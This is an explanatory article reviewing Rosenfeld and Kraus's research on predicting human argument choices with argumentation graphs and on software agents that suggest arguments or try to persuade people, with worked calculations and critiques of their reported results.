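# Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus's agents that predict, suggest and make arguments

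## Background: argument graphs and the question Rosenfeld and Kraus asked

Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus are computer scientists at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Between 2014 and 2016 they studied how people choose arguments in a discussion, and they used the results to build software agents that either help a person argue or argue with a person directly. They started from Argumentation Theory, which in their papers means a branch of logic and artificial intelligence that represents a dispute as a network of statements and works out which ones a reasoner should accept. Rosenfeld and Kraus asked whether they could use the same mathematics to predict what an ordinary person will say next.

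### The researchers and their papers

Rosenfeld did this work as Kraus's doctoral student. Bar-Ilan University's *Dr. Ariel Rosenfeld* gives 2017 as the year of his doctorate. His dissertation won the Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award, a prize for research on autonomous agents. Avi Rosenfeld, who has also published with Kraus, including on negotiation software, is a different person.

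Rosenfeld and Kraus presented their first argumentation paper, *Argumentation theory in the field* (2014), at a workshop in Forlì-Cesena, Italy, in July 2014. They reported that the basic principles of argumentation theory explain real human argument poorly and need adapting. In *Providing Arguments in Discussions Based on the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior* (2015), presented six months later at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in Austin, they added a machine-learning model that predicts a speaker's next argument and an agent, PRH, that suggests arguments to one party during a conversation. A much longer journal version, *Providing Arguments in Discussions on the Basis of the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior* (2016), extended the work to nine suggesting agents and more than 1,000 participants. *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems* accepted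 it in March 2016.

By then the two had turned to persuasion. Their April 2016 workshop paper, *Strategical Argumentative Agent for Human Persuasion*, introduced SPA, an agent that argues with people to change their minds. A full paper followed at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence that year. Their 2018 book, *Predicting Human Decision-Making*, presents argument, security, negotiation, voting, driving and games as fields where a machine can act on predictions of human choices. It also discusses the ethics of doing so.

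### Statements, attacks and supports

The modern form of the theory comes from Phan Minh Dung, who worked at the Asian Institute of Technology in Bangkok. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), Dung ignored everything inside an argument, including its premises and wording. He represented each argument as a point and drew an arrow from it to each argument it attacks. His guiding idea was an old saying about the advantage of having the last word, which he adapted to mean that a statement is believable if a reasoner can defend it against every argument that attacks it.

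People often give further reasons for a point already made, and a graph that shows only attacks can't represent this. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2005), in *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, therefore also used arrows for support. Rosenfeld and Kraus adopted this version, a triple ⟨A, R, S⟩ in which A is a finite set of arguments, the relation R records which argument attacks which, and the relation S records which supports which. The papers call this an argumentation framework; "argument graph" is a plainer name for it.

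One example runs through both of the papers on suggesting arguments. A couple is discussing whether to buy an SUV. One spouse proposes it, and the other replies that they can't afford it. Each participant in the study took the place of the first spouse and picked the next thing to say from four options: a bank offers good car loans; interest rates on car loans will be high; SUVs are very safe, and safety matters to the couple; taxes on SUVs are high. With the two opening statements that makes six arguments, and Rosenfeld and Kraus connected them with five arrows:

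- "Safe" supports "buy an SUV".
- "Too expensive" attacks "buy an SUV".
- "High taxes" supports "too expensive".
- "Car loans are available" attacks "too expensive".
- "High interest" attacks "car loans are available".

The participants never saw this graph. They saw the short exchange and the four options, in shuffled order.

### Which arguments can stand together

In this field, a semantics is a rule that selects the sets of arguments in a graph that a reasoner can accept together. Each such set is called an extension, and an argument that belongs to one counts as justified. All of Dung's semantics start with the very weak requirement that a set be conflict-free, meaning that no member attacks another. "High taxes" and "car loans are available" can be in the same set because neither attacks the other, but "high interest" and "car loans are available" cannot because there is an attack between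 them.

A set can easily be conflict-free (the empty set is), so Dung also requires that it defend its members. A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. The set containing only "too expensive" is not admissible, because nothing in it attacks the loan argument. Adding "high interest", which does attack the loan argument, makes the set admissible.

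Rosenfeld and Kraus tested the grounded, preferred and stable semantics. The grounded semantics, the most cautious of the three, starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and repeatedly adds every argument the set defends until there are none left to add. A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot be enlarged without becoming inadmissible, and a graph may have more than one. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, which some graphs don't have.

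Dung illustrates how these can differ with the example of Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker, and so presumably a pacifist, but also a Republican, and so presumably not a pacifist. Each argument attacks the other. There are two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments, and both are stable. The grounded extension is empty because a cautious reasoner starts by accepting arguments that have no attackers, and here there are none.

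The SUV graph is easier because it has no loops, and on such graphs all three semantics yield the same single extension. Nothing attacks "safe", "high taxes" or "high interest", so all three are in the extension. "Too expensive" is also in, because its only attacker is the loan argument, which "high interest" attacks. "Buy an SUV" is out because "too expensive" attacks it and its only possible defender, the loan argument, is defeated. Of the four options offered to the participant, all but the loan argument are justified.

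That derivation didn't use the support arrows, but the result can depend on what support means. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2013), in *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs*, compared several incompatible readings. On the "deductive" reading, whoever accepts the supporting argument must also accept the supported one. Accepting "safe" would then commit the couple to buying, and since "too expensive" rules out buying, "safe" would fall too. Two of the four options would then be unjustified. On the "necessary" reading, the supported argument can be accepted only if its supporter is, and the extension stays the same. The loan argument fails on both readings. The deductive reading seems a poor fit for this couple, who can agree both that SUVs are safe and that they can't have one. Researchers still debate what support should mean. Müller and Vesic, for instance, recover the deductive reading as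 a special case of a more general account.

### A strength for each argument

Extensions sort arguments into those that are in and those that are out. A gradual valuation instead gives each argument a number, which it computes from the numbers of its direct attackers and supporters. Rosenfeld and Kraus used a formula on a scale from −1 to 1, which Amgoud, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, in *On the bipolarity in argumentation frameworks*, also set out. For a given argument, let x be the sum of (value + 1)/2 over its supporters, and y the same sum over its attackers. Its strength is then

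g(x, y) = 1/(1 + y) − 1/(1 + x).

More or stronger support raises an argument's strength, and more or stronger attack lowers it. An argument with no arrows coming in has x = y = 0, so its strength is 1 − 1 = 0. The calculation starts with these arguments and then moves to the ones they point to.

The loan argument has one attacker, "high interest", whose value of 0 contributes (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. So y = 0.5, x = 0, and the loan argument's strength is 1/1.5 − 1, or about −0.33. "High taxes" supports "too expensive", which gives x = 0.5, and the weakened loan argument attacks it, which gives y = (−0.33 + 1)/2, or about 0.33. The strength of "too expensive" is therefore 0.75 − 0.67, or about 0.08. The calculation ends with "buy an SUV".

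| Argument | Attack total y | Support total x | Strength | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| High taxes | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| High interest | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Car loans are available | 0.50 | 0 | −0.33 | no |
| Too expensive | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.08 | yes |
| Buy an SUV | 0.54 | 0.50 | −0.02 | no |

Rosenfeld and Kraus report the same −0.33 for the loan argument and 0 for the other three options. (The appendix to the journal version swaps the labels for attack and support in the general formula. Read literally it would make the loan argument +0.33, so the slip is in the printing and did not reach the results.)

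The loan is the weakest option under both methods. "Buy an SUV" is out under the three semantics but nearly a tie under the valuation, because the car's safety still carries some weight. Amgoud and colleagues point out that the valuation has a limitation too, since a strength of 0 can mean either that attack and support balance exactly or that nobody has said anything about the argument.

### What people chose

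The participants were 64 American workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 78 Israeli computer science students. Their most popular choice was the loan argument, which 37% picked. In total, 72% picked either the loan or "high taxes", the two options that bear directly on the last thing said.

If 72% chose one of those two, about 35% chose "high taxes", so the loan argument's 37% put it ahead by only about three people out of 142, too few to make much of. A comparison with chance is more informative. Three of the four options are justified, so someone choosing at random would pick a justified one 75% of the time, but the participants did so only 63% of the time. In this scenario, whether an argument is justified is a misleading guide to what people will say.

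One could reply that the participants were arguing rather well. The loan argument counts as unjustified only because of "high interest", which neither spouse has mentioned. If the graph included only what the couple would have said after that move (the purchase, the cost and the loan), nothing would attack the loan argument. It would defeat "too expensive" and so defend the purchase, as the first spouse wants. "High taxes", although justified, helps the other side. This defence partly works, but it doesn't explain why 35% chose "high taxes", and all the participants could see "high interest" in the list of options. Rosenfeld and Kraus preferred a simpler explanation, that people stay close to the current focus of the conversation. On that account, the safety of SUVs was a good argument but off the subject.

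Participants may also have held beliefs that the graph of six statements about an SUV leaves out. Someone who believes that car loans are cheap will not regard "high interest" as much of an attack. In *On Validating Theories of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Prakken raises this as a general problem with testing theories of abstract argumentation on everyday examples, because it is hard to tell whether a person rejects a pattern of reasoning or is adding unstated information. Prakken also warns that graphs drawn straight from ordinary sentences, with no theory of what is inside an argument, can turn out ad hoc, and this concern applies to the SUV graph too.

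### How people should argue and how they do

Dung presented his 1995 paper as a study of the "fundamental mechanism" that humans use in argumentation. That is a descriptive aim, since it concerns what people in fact do. But his definitions are normative, because they set a standard for good reasoning by specifying what a rational agent accepts. His evidence comes from other logical systems, game theory and the problem of finding stable marriages, and the paper includes no observations of people arguing.

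Prakken, writing about a later experiment by other researchers, doubts that data on how people actually argue can show a normative theory to be right or wrong. In his view, such data can instead test whether the theory's concepts are natural enough for people to apply. That seems correct, and it limits what the SUV result can show. Even if many people make an argument that fails under the grounded semantics, the semantics may still be a sound standard that many people fail to meet, just as common mistakes in addition are no evidence against arithmetic. The result is, however, evidence against using the semantics to predict which arguments people will make.

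Rosenfeld and Kraus wanted to predict what people would say in an argument. In their survey of earlier work, they found only two studies that had directly compared the theory with human reasoning, and neither had tried to make such predictions. In one, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues used a questionnaire to test whether people go back to believing an argument once something defeats its attacker, as "high interest" defeats the attacker of "too expensive". Existing software for supporting discussions was normative and guided its users toward logically orderly debate. Rosenfeld and Kraus knew of no argumentation system built on a description of how people argue.

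This leads to three tasks, each with its own measure of success. The narrowest is prediction, where the agent names the argument a speaker will use next, given the conversation so far, and is scored on how often it is right. In suggestion, the agent follows a conversation between two people and uses its predictions to offer arguments to one of them. It succeeds if that person likes the arguments and uses them. Perfect predictions might make poor suggestions, since they would offer people only what they were about to say anyway. In persuasion, the agent takes part in the conversation itself. It chooses arguments for their effect on the other person and succeeds if that person's opinion changes.

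## Predicting a person's next argument and suggesting arguments

A program that predicts what people will say in a discussion needs records of earlier discussions. Rosenfeld and Kraus (2016) used four sets of records in *Providing Arguments in Discussions on the Basis of the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, ranging from multiple-choice answers to open conversation.

### Questionnaires, phone calls and chats

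The SUV exchange was one of six scenarios in a questionnaire that all 142 participants completed. The other five had the same form. In one, two reporters discuss whether to publish a story about a minister; in another, two doctors discuss whether a patient should get a prosthesis.

The phone calls came from an existing collection of American conversations recorded in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The callers discussed the death penalty in 33 calls and whether a judge or a jury should decide sentences in 31. An annotator removed the greetings and small talk, listed the arguments and drew the arrows between them, consulting a second expert when in doubt. This produced a graph of 30 arguments about the death penalty and one of 20 about jury trials. The average call contained seven arguments.

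For the flu chats, 144 Israeli students talked in pairs about whether to get vaccinated that winter. They could send only arguments from a list of 40, half for and half against, plus linking phrases such as "I agree" and "However". The 72 chats averaged 14 arguments each.

Finally, 150 people (110 students and 40 Intel employees) each held three typed discussions a month apart, with a different partner each time. The topics were compulsory voting, legal gambling and flu vaccination. The aim was to test whether a person's habits on one topic help predict what they say on another.

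### Do people use justified arguments?

In the questionnaires, people chose a justified argument 67.3% of the time. Every scenario offered at least two justified replies out of four, and the SUV and reporter scenarios offered three, so at least 58% of random choices would have been justified on average. The questionnaires therefore show at most a mild preference for justified arguments. Rosenfeld and Kraus add that only 8% of people chose justified arguments in all six scenarios. Someone who picks a justified argument two times out of three would do so in all six scenarios only about 9% of the time, so the 8% adds almost no information to the 67.3%.

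The phone calls are stronger evidence because Rosenfeld and Kraus compared the callers' choice of arguments with chance in their 2015 conference paper. Of the arguments callers used, 41% to 43% were justified, depending on the semantics. Of the arguments available, 40% were justified in the death penalty graph and 50% in the jury graph, so callers used justified arguments about as often as if they had ignored justification.

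The results from the flu chats seem consistent with this, but two papers describe the same percentages differently. The 2015 paper gives 44%, 49% and 41% as the share of *arguments* that were justified under the three semantics, when half of the arguments on the list were justified. The journal version gives them as the share of *speakers* whose arguments all fitted into one extension, calculated from only the arguments used in that chat. The two descriptions are probably not both right.

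Requiring all of a speaker's arguments to fit into one extension is a strict test, because a single argument outside it is enough to fail. Across the three topics, 20% to 38% of speakers passed when the extensions came from the full graph, and 33% to 59% passed when they came from the arguments in that conversation. Someone who picked three arguments at random from a graph in which half are justified would pass one time in eight, so these low percentages are not in themselves evidence against the theory.

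Rosenfeld and Kraus were most surprised that 22% of speakers broke even the weakest rule, conflict-freedom, by using two arguments that attack each other. They had expected everyone to follow it. Some of these speakers may have contradicted themselves, but a person who concedes a point or changes their mind during a discussion would also break it.

There is also the question of whose arrows these were. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, object that the researchers judged people against graphs that an annotator had drawn, without asking the speakers which arguments they thought were in conflict. In their own experiment they had people read dialogues in five stages, rate their agreement with each statement and mark the relations they saw. Participants often saw different relations from the intended ones. Polberg and Hunter also point out that the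 semantics in the test came from an early treatment of support, which later methods have superseded. On their view the result counts against those particular definitions and leaves the rest of argumentation theory largely untouched. (They describe the flu chats, wrongly, as conversations with a chatbot, but neither criticism depends on that.)

### Accepting an argument and saying it

Even with perfect graphs, the test would be strange, because a semantics describes what a reasoner can accept, and people accept many arguments they have no reason to voice. An argument may be obvious, off the subject, or helpful to the other side. To test whether a semantics describes human reasoning, a researcher should ask people which arguments they accept.

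Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested Dung's theory of argumentation with 20 people in Dubai. Participants read, for example, that Mary does not limit her phone usage and therefore has a large phone bill, and rated the conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Average confidence in such conclusions was 5.9. It fell to 4.0 when participants also read a counterargument (Mary has a speech disorder, so she does limit her phone usage), and rose to 5.2 when they read an argument that defeated the counterargument (Mary is a singer, so she has no speech disorder). Dung's theory predicts the direction of both changes but not the incomplete recovery, since all the standard semantics accept the original argument again in full.

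In a follow-up with 47 people, some participants saw two defending arguments that also attacked each other, one that Cody is a rabbit and one that Cody is a cat. Either would mean that Cody is not a bird. As in the Nixon example, the grounded semantics accepts none of the arguments, but the preferred semantics accepts the argument that both of them defend. Participants' confidence in that argument recovered as much as it did with a single defender, which favours the preferred semantics.

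Other experiments on acceptance had broadly similar results. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, found that people's judgements matched the formal theory in most cases. Some exceptions came from outside knowledge, as when a participant refused to believe a weather forecast because forecasts are "notoriously inaccurate". Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, found that the preferred semantics and CF2, a newer semantics that deals with certain loops of attacks, predicted what people accept better than the grounded semantics did. Polberg and Hunter's results were less favourable. In their longer dialogues, people expressed more degrees of agreement than "accept", "reject" and "undecided", and their agreement often depended on beliefs they did not state. Cerutti, Cramer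 and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical cognitive studies about formal argumentation*, survey this research and observe that the usual ways of defending a formal model, such as translating it into another logic, often fail to show how well it reflects human reasoning.

So the semantics describe what people accept with some success, at least in short and simple cases. Rosenfeld and Kraus go too far when they conclude that the theory's fundamental principles cannot explain much of human argument. But this objection does not undermine their narrower conclusion that the theory is poor at predicting what people will say next, which is the conclusion that matters for building an agent.

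### Staying close to the subject

Their alternative is the relevance heuristic, which predicts that people use arguments only a few arrows away from the current point. Rosenfeld and Kraus tried 15 ways of measuring that distance. Only some of them follow the direction of the arrows. They measure from a candidate argument to the last argument made, the nearest argument already used, or the issue under discussion. The best were the directed distance to the last argument, the directed distance to the issue, and the smaller of these two.

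With a single guess, these three measures were right 35% to 40% of the time in the questionnaires, where blind guessing scores 25%. They were right 14% to 17% of the time in the calls and flu chats, where blind guessing scores at most 5%. With three guesses, they were right 57% of the time on average in the calls and chats.

The 57% figure for three guesses is hard to reconcile with the others. If the second and third guesses had been right as often as the first, three guesses would have reached about 48%. The later guesses must therefore have been right more often than the first, which is odd for a ranking that puts its best guess on top. Rosenfeld and Kraus do not comment on this. Perhaps the top guess was often an argument that someone had already used.

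### How the predictor works

The relevance heuristic treats all speakers alike. The predictor adds information about the particular speaker and learns from earlier discussions of the same topic. It first describes each argument in the graph in three ways.

The argument's *strength* consists of its gradual valuation and a simpler ratio, its number of supporters divided by its total number of supporters and attackers. These counts include indirect relations, so attacking an attacker counts as support. An argument with neither supporters nor attackers gets 0.5. *Relevance* consists of the three best distances. The *confirmation factor* is positive if the argument supports something the speaker has already said, negative if it attacks something they have said, and neutral if it does neither or both. For the spouse who wants the SUV, "safe" and "car loans are available" are positive, while "high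 taxes" and "high interest" are negative.

The program describes the speaker by the average strength and relevance of the arguments they have used so far, how often they chose a confirming argument when one was available, and their position on the issue, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If the speaker has not stated a position, the program uses the share of their arguments that favour the proposal. Five further features record the last two arguments from each side and which side spoke last.

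All of this goes into a list of numbers and labels, **x**, which is paired with the argument the person used next. A learning algorithm uses many such pairs to build a function from **x** to a ranking of all the arguments in the graph. Rosenfeld and Kraus compared a small neural network, a decision tree and a support vector machine. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of tests on the features, and a support vector machine finds the boundaries that best separate cases with different answers.

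The support vector machine did best on the questionnaires. Given a person's answers to five scenarios, it predicted the sixth correctly 72% of the time for the Americans and 78% for the Israelis. With only one earlier answer from an American, it was right 42% of the time, barely better than always predicting the most popular answer (41%), so almost all of the improvement came from having more of the person's answers. A model trained on the Americans was still right 76% of the time on the Israelis, and one trained on the Israelis was right 69% of the time on the Americans.

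The distance to the last argument was the most informative feature in both groups, followed by the gradual valuation. Argumentation theory was therefore somewhat useful as a source of features, even though its extensions made poor predictions. In the calls and flu chats, the valuation mattered much less and who spoke last mattered more.

The decision tree was the best method for calls and chats. Rosenfeld and Kraus trained it on all the conversations about a topic except one, predicted each step of the one left out, and repeated this for every conversation. On the death penalty, the argument the caller used was among the top three guesses 71% to 76% of the time, depending on how far into the call the predictions began. Results on the other two topics were very similar. The "76% accuracy" in the abstracts of both papers is this top-three figure.

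They also compared the predictor with a baseline that looks only at the speaker's previous argument and names whatever most often follows it, much as a simple text model guesses the next word from the last one. The comparison used the mean reciprocal rank. If the argument a person used stood at position rᵢ in the i-th of N rankings, then

MRR = (1/N) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N).

A method that always ranks the right argument first scores 1, and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5. The predictor scored 0.48 on the death penalty, 0.51 on flu vaccination and 0.58 on jury trials, while the baseline scored 0.34 to 0.36.

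Predictions were most accurate, at 88% to 91%, when a speaker made two arguments in a row. The second argument always directly supported the first.

### Learning from other topics

The predictor needs earlier discussions of the same topic, which are expensive to collect and annotate. Rosenfeld and Kraus therefore tried transfer learning, which uses data from one task to help with another. A model trained on discussions of gambling cannot predict a specific argument about vaccines, so they had it predict a description of the argument, made up of five numbers: its strength, its three distances and its confirmation factor. The loan argument in the SUV scenario, for instance, is (−0.33, 1, 2, 1, 1). The program predicted these numbers for the next argument, then found the arguments on the new topic that matched them most closely.

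Three guesses made in this way were right only 12% of the time. Three blind guesses from the flu list would score 7.5%, and the relevance heuristic, which needs no training, scored 57%. The method did this poorly even though the test favoured it, because the researchers chose the weights for measuring a close match by how well they worked on the same topic being tested.

They suggest that people may argue differently on different topics, or that these topics had too little in common. The five-number description may also be a reason. The program predicted the numbers fairly well, with an average error of about half a step for the distances. But in a graph of 40 arguments, many will be one or two steps away and have similar strengths, so even a good description may fit a dozen of them.

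### Nine agents that suggest arguments

Rosenfeld and Kraus built nine agents and tested each in 17 chats about flu vaccination. Some agents suggested predicted arguments, some suggested less expected ones, and some suggested a mixture. One person in each chat had an agent. After the first two arguments, the agent displayed three suggestions beside the conversation and replaced them whenever either person made a new argument.

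This time people typed whatever they liked. The study used a Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a hidden human expert read each message as it arrived and matched it to one of the 40 listed arguments. No software could do this reliably in 2016, although a present-day language model can. People had to type out a suggestion instead of clicking on it, which discouraged them from using suggestions out of laziness.

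| Agent | What it suggests | Share of the user's arguments that it had suggested |
|---|---|---|
| PRH | Two predicted arguments and the most relevant other one | 62% |
| Relevance only | The three arguments nearest to the last one | 47% |
| Transfer and relevance | Two arguments from the transfer method and the most relevant other one | 42% |
| Prediction only | The top three predictions, leaving out arguments already made | 26% |
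| Transfer only | Three arguments from the transfer method | 25% |
| Prediction with repeats | The top three predictions, including arguments already made | 19% |
| Theory-based | The three nearest arguments in the grounded extension | 11% |
| Random | Three arguments not yet made | 10% |
| Least relevant | The three arguments farthest from the last one | 3% |

PRH clearly did best, and the theory-based agent did about as well as the random one. The two transfer agents are not quite comparable with the rest, because their users had already held two discussions for the study and the agents had no earlier flu chats to learn from.

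At the end, users rated the benefit of their agent on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. All 17 PRH users gave a positive rating, five of them very positive. Twelve of 17 users rated the prediction-only agent positively, and the same number did so for the relevance-only agent. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.04 for 17 against 12, as Rosenfeld and Kraus reported in 2015. That is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but correcting for the two comparisons would put it above, so the evidence that users preferred PRH to its closest alternatives is suggestive but thin.

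Nobody gave any agent a negative rating, not even the one that showed the least relevant arguments it could find. Rosenfeld and Kraus find this encouraging because it suggests that unwanted advice did not bother people. But the students may have rated the agents politely because they had just been paid the price of a coffee and a pastry.

### Why did people use so few of the predictions?

The prediction-only agent scored 26%, but it should have done much better. Its score is the share of the user's arguments that had appeared among its three suggestions, whether or not the user noticed them. Even if users had ignored the suggestions, a predictor that names the next argument in three guesses more than 70% of the time should have scored near 70%, or a little less if the opening arguments, made before any suggestions appeared, count against it.

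Rosenfeld and Kraus think that predicted arguments pleased people by confirming their views but seemed too trite to use without feeling unoriginal. They think relevant arguments were fresher, though some did not fit the user's beliefs, and that PRH combined the advantages of both. This may be part of the explanation, but it could account for the whole fall in the score from about 70% to 26% only if people dropped most of what they were about to say because a computer had just suggested it.

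A more mundane explanation is that the predictor was no longer accurate. It had learned from chats in which both people chose from a visible list of 40 arguments, but now it had to predict people who typed freely without a list. People reading through a list will pick arguments they would not otherwise have thought of. The method did work well on phone calls, which are also free conversation, but there it had learned from other phone calls. The change to free chat hurt the relevance-only agent much less. That agent had learned nothing from the restricted chats, and it scored 47%, compared with the heuristic's earlier 57%. Rosenfeld and Kraus do not report how accurate the predictor was in the free chats, so the cause is uncertain, but the change of setting seems more likely to be the main one.

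The same reasoning applies to PRH's 62%. An argument counts as coming from the agent even if the user would have made it anyway, so the figure does not show that PRH influenced what anyone said. The random agent's result suggests that merely displaying a suggestion has little effect. Three arguments picked at random from 40 would match about 8% of what people say, and the random agent scored 10%. Better suggestions may well have influenced people more. Rosenfeld and Kraus found that people who used more suggestions also reported more benefit (a correlation of 0.78), but they warn that good arguments could have caused both.

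Rosenfeld and Kraus could have done a better test with the same chats, because only one person in each chat had an agent. They could have run PRH on the other person's side of the conversation and counted how often that person happened to make an argument it would have suggested. This would have shown how much of the 62% was coincidence.

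## The agent that argues to change a person's mind

PRH leaves the arguing to its user, whereas SPA, the Strategical POMDP Agent, argues directly with the other person, the persuadee. Hunter (2016), in *Computational Persuasion with Applications in Behaviour Change*, calls this kind of program an automated persuasion system. Hunter argues that a good persuader uses only the few arguments most likely to work on a particular person. In one of Hunter's examples, a program suggests an exercise class to someone who finds classes boring, and then indoor climbing, which the person thinks is too expensive. The program asks whether the person works. They don't, so it mentions a climbing course that is free for the unemployed. That argument would not have worked on someone with a job, so the program needs a model of the person it is talking to.

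### A graph of one person's beliefs

The SUV graph was the same for everyone, but SPA's model gives each persuadee their own graph. Each argument is labeled with the person's initial belief in it, and each arrow is weighted by how much the person thinks one argument bears on the other.

An argument's influence along an arrow is the smaller of two numbers, the argument's value and the arrow's weight. Someone may be certain that SUVs are expensive and still not care much about money, in which case the low weight limits the influence. Someone who cares a great deal about money but doubts that SUVs are expensive is also hard to move, because of the low value. Rosenfeld and Kraus then use nearly the same formula as in their earlier work:

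v(a) = max{1/(1 + y) − 1/(1 + x), initial belief in a}

The totals x (for support) and y (for attack) work as before, except that an argument with influence i adds (i + 1)/2 to its total.

Suppose the spouse who doubts the SUV starts with a belief of −0.2 in buying it and believes "too expensive" at 0.6. The arrow from that argument to the purchase has a weight of only 0.4, which limits the influence to 0.4. So y = 0.7, and the first part of the formula gives 1/1.7 − 1, or about −0.41. The initial belief of −0.2 is higher, so the value stays at −0.2. Now the other spouse says that SUVs are safe. If the doubter believes this at 0.8 and the arrow's weight is 0.9, the influence is 0.8 and x = 0.9. The formula then gives 1/1.7 − 1/1.9, or about 0.06, so the doubter now slightly favours the purchase.

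Rosenfeld and Kraus illustrate the valuation with a student who is deciding whether to take a master's degree, but their printed numbers are inconsistent. They give one of the arguments, a, a value of −0.43. An attack total of 0.75 with no support produces that number (1/1.75 − 1), but this calculation omits the last step, the comparison with initial belief. The student's initial belief in a is 0.1, so v(a) should be 0.1. They also set the initial belief in the issue, taking the degree, at 0.5 in one place and 0.3 in another. With 0.5, the issue gets a value of about 0.53, which falls back to 0.5 if either of its two lines of support is removed. With 0.3, the full graph still gives about 0.53, but removing a line of support would lower the value more.

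### What this model cannot represent

Because the formula takes a maximum, a person's belief in the model can never fall below its initial level. The model therefore cannot represent an attempt at persuasion that backfires. A planner that relies on it will not account for any risk from a clumsy or irritating argument, except the time it takes up.

The floor applies to every argument in the graph, including the persuadee's objections, so a rebuttal can only cancel belief that an objection has gained from its own supporters. In the SUV example, the doubter starts out believing "too expensive" at 0.6, and no attack can push that belief lower. Replying that a bank offers good car loans therefore has no effect in SPA's model, although this reply was the most popular choice in the questionnaire.

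Support has the opposite problem, because even an argument that the persuadee neither believes nor disbelieves, which has a value of 0, adds 0.5 to x. If nothing attacks the issue and the initial belief in it is 0, one such argument raises its value to 0.33, two to 0.50, three to 0.60 and four to 0.67. An argument the persuadee almost completely rejects, with a value of −0.9, still adds 0.05. Every supporting argument therefore raises the total, however weak it is, and the issue's value rises too once it is above the floor, but real listeners often take a weak argument as a sign that the speaker has no better ones.

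### Planning a conversation

In the master's-degree example, with an initial belief of 0.5, neither line of support has any effect unless the other is there too. A program that judged each argument only by its immediate effect would see no reason to begin. SPA therefore has to plan several arguments ahead, and it has to do so without seeing the persuadee's graph. Rosenfeld and Kraus treated this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of choosing actions step by step when the true state is hidden. Its parts are as follows:

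- The hidden state is the persuadee's graph, with its beliefs and weights.
- An action is an argument that SPA puts forward.
- The observation is the dialogue, which is all that SPA can see.
- The reward is the value of the issue in the persuadee's graph when the conversation ends.

SPA discounts later rewards. If a conversation lasts T exchanges and the discount factor is γ, a number below 1, SPA looks for the way of arguing that gives the highest expected value of γᵀ × v(issue). With a γ of 0.9, one more exchange is worth having only if it raises the expected final value by more than 11%. Hunter gives a practical reason for keeping such conversations short, that people lose interest. Without the discount, SPA would also have little reason to stop, since almost any supporting argument helps in its model.

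No one can solve a POMDP of this size exactly, so Rosenfeld and Kraus used an approximate method called POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which estimates how good an argument is by simulating many conversations. In *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021) accept that POMDPs are in a sense more powerful than the method they chose for their own agent, but point out that the number of possible states grows extremely fast when a program models an opponent in an argument.

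The program starts each imaginary conversation by sampling a graph for an imaginary persuadee from an estimate of what people's graphs look like, which Rosenfeld and Kraus made from past dialogues and questionnaires. It then tries an argument and updates the graph, and the predictor described in the previous section supplies the reply. The two sides alternate until the conversation ends, and the program credits the final value of the issue to every choice that SPA made.

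The program stores the results in a tree, with a branch for each argument and each reply. If both sides had ten arguments to choose from, two exchanges could already go 10,000 ways, so it cannot try everything equally often. At a point h in the conversation, POMCP in its standard form picks the argument a with the highest score

V(h, a) + c × √(ln N(h) / N(h, a)),

where V(h, a) is the average result of using a at that point, N(h) is how often the search has reached the point, N(h, a) is how often it has tried a there, and c is a constant. The square root is large for arguments that the search has rarely tried. It therefore gives each argument some chance and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. During a real conversation, the actual replies also narrow down which of the sampled graphs could belong to this person.

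The search ran for 72 hours and completed more than 22,700 simulated sessions. The main attraction of the method is that it allows more sessions than any laboratory could recruit students for. But a strategy that works on simulated people will work on real ones only if the simulation is accurate, and a planner will exploit any errors in the simulation.

Recent evidence suggests that this is a serious concern. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had a language model try to persuade people, who rated their belief after every message instead of only at the beginning and end. About half of them barely moved. The rest shifted a good deal early on and then drifted part of the way back. Language models told to play the person being persuaded did not reproduce these patterns well and responded too readily to a naive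 persuader. A simulated person with an explicit network of beliefs did much better. On a 100-point scale of how human the conversations looked, it scored 81, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary language model.

That result supports SPA's general approach, since SPA's simulated students also have explicit beliefs that change with each argument. The support is weaker than it appears from the scores, because another language model did the judging. The result also doesn't test SPA's particular formula, which would need the same turn-by-turn comparison with real people.

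### Two experiments with students

The workshop paper, *Strategical Argumentative Agent for Human Persuasion*, reported preliminary experiments in which SPA changed attitudes more than two baseline agents did. Rosenfeld and Kraus went on to compare SPA with one baseline agent and with human conversation on two questions, whether to enrol in a master's degree and whether to choose cake or an energy bar. These are the numbers of people who moved:

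| Question | After talking to SPA | After talking to the baseline agent | After talking to another student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree | 4 of 15 (27%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 15 of 56 (27%) |
| Cake or energy bar | 3 of 15 (20%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 3 of 28 (11%) |

Of the four people whose opinion of the master's degree SPA changed, three went from positive to very positive. This is a success by SPA's measure, because the reward is the final value of the issue. But it is a much smaller achievement than turning an opponent into a supporter, and at most one of the 15 people can have changed sides.

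Rosenfeld and Kraus concluded that SPA persuades people significantly more often than the baseline agent does, and no worse than people persuade each other. The printed counts support neither claim.

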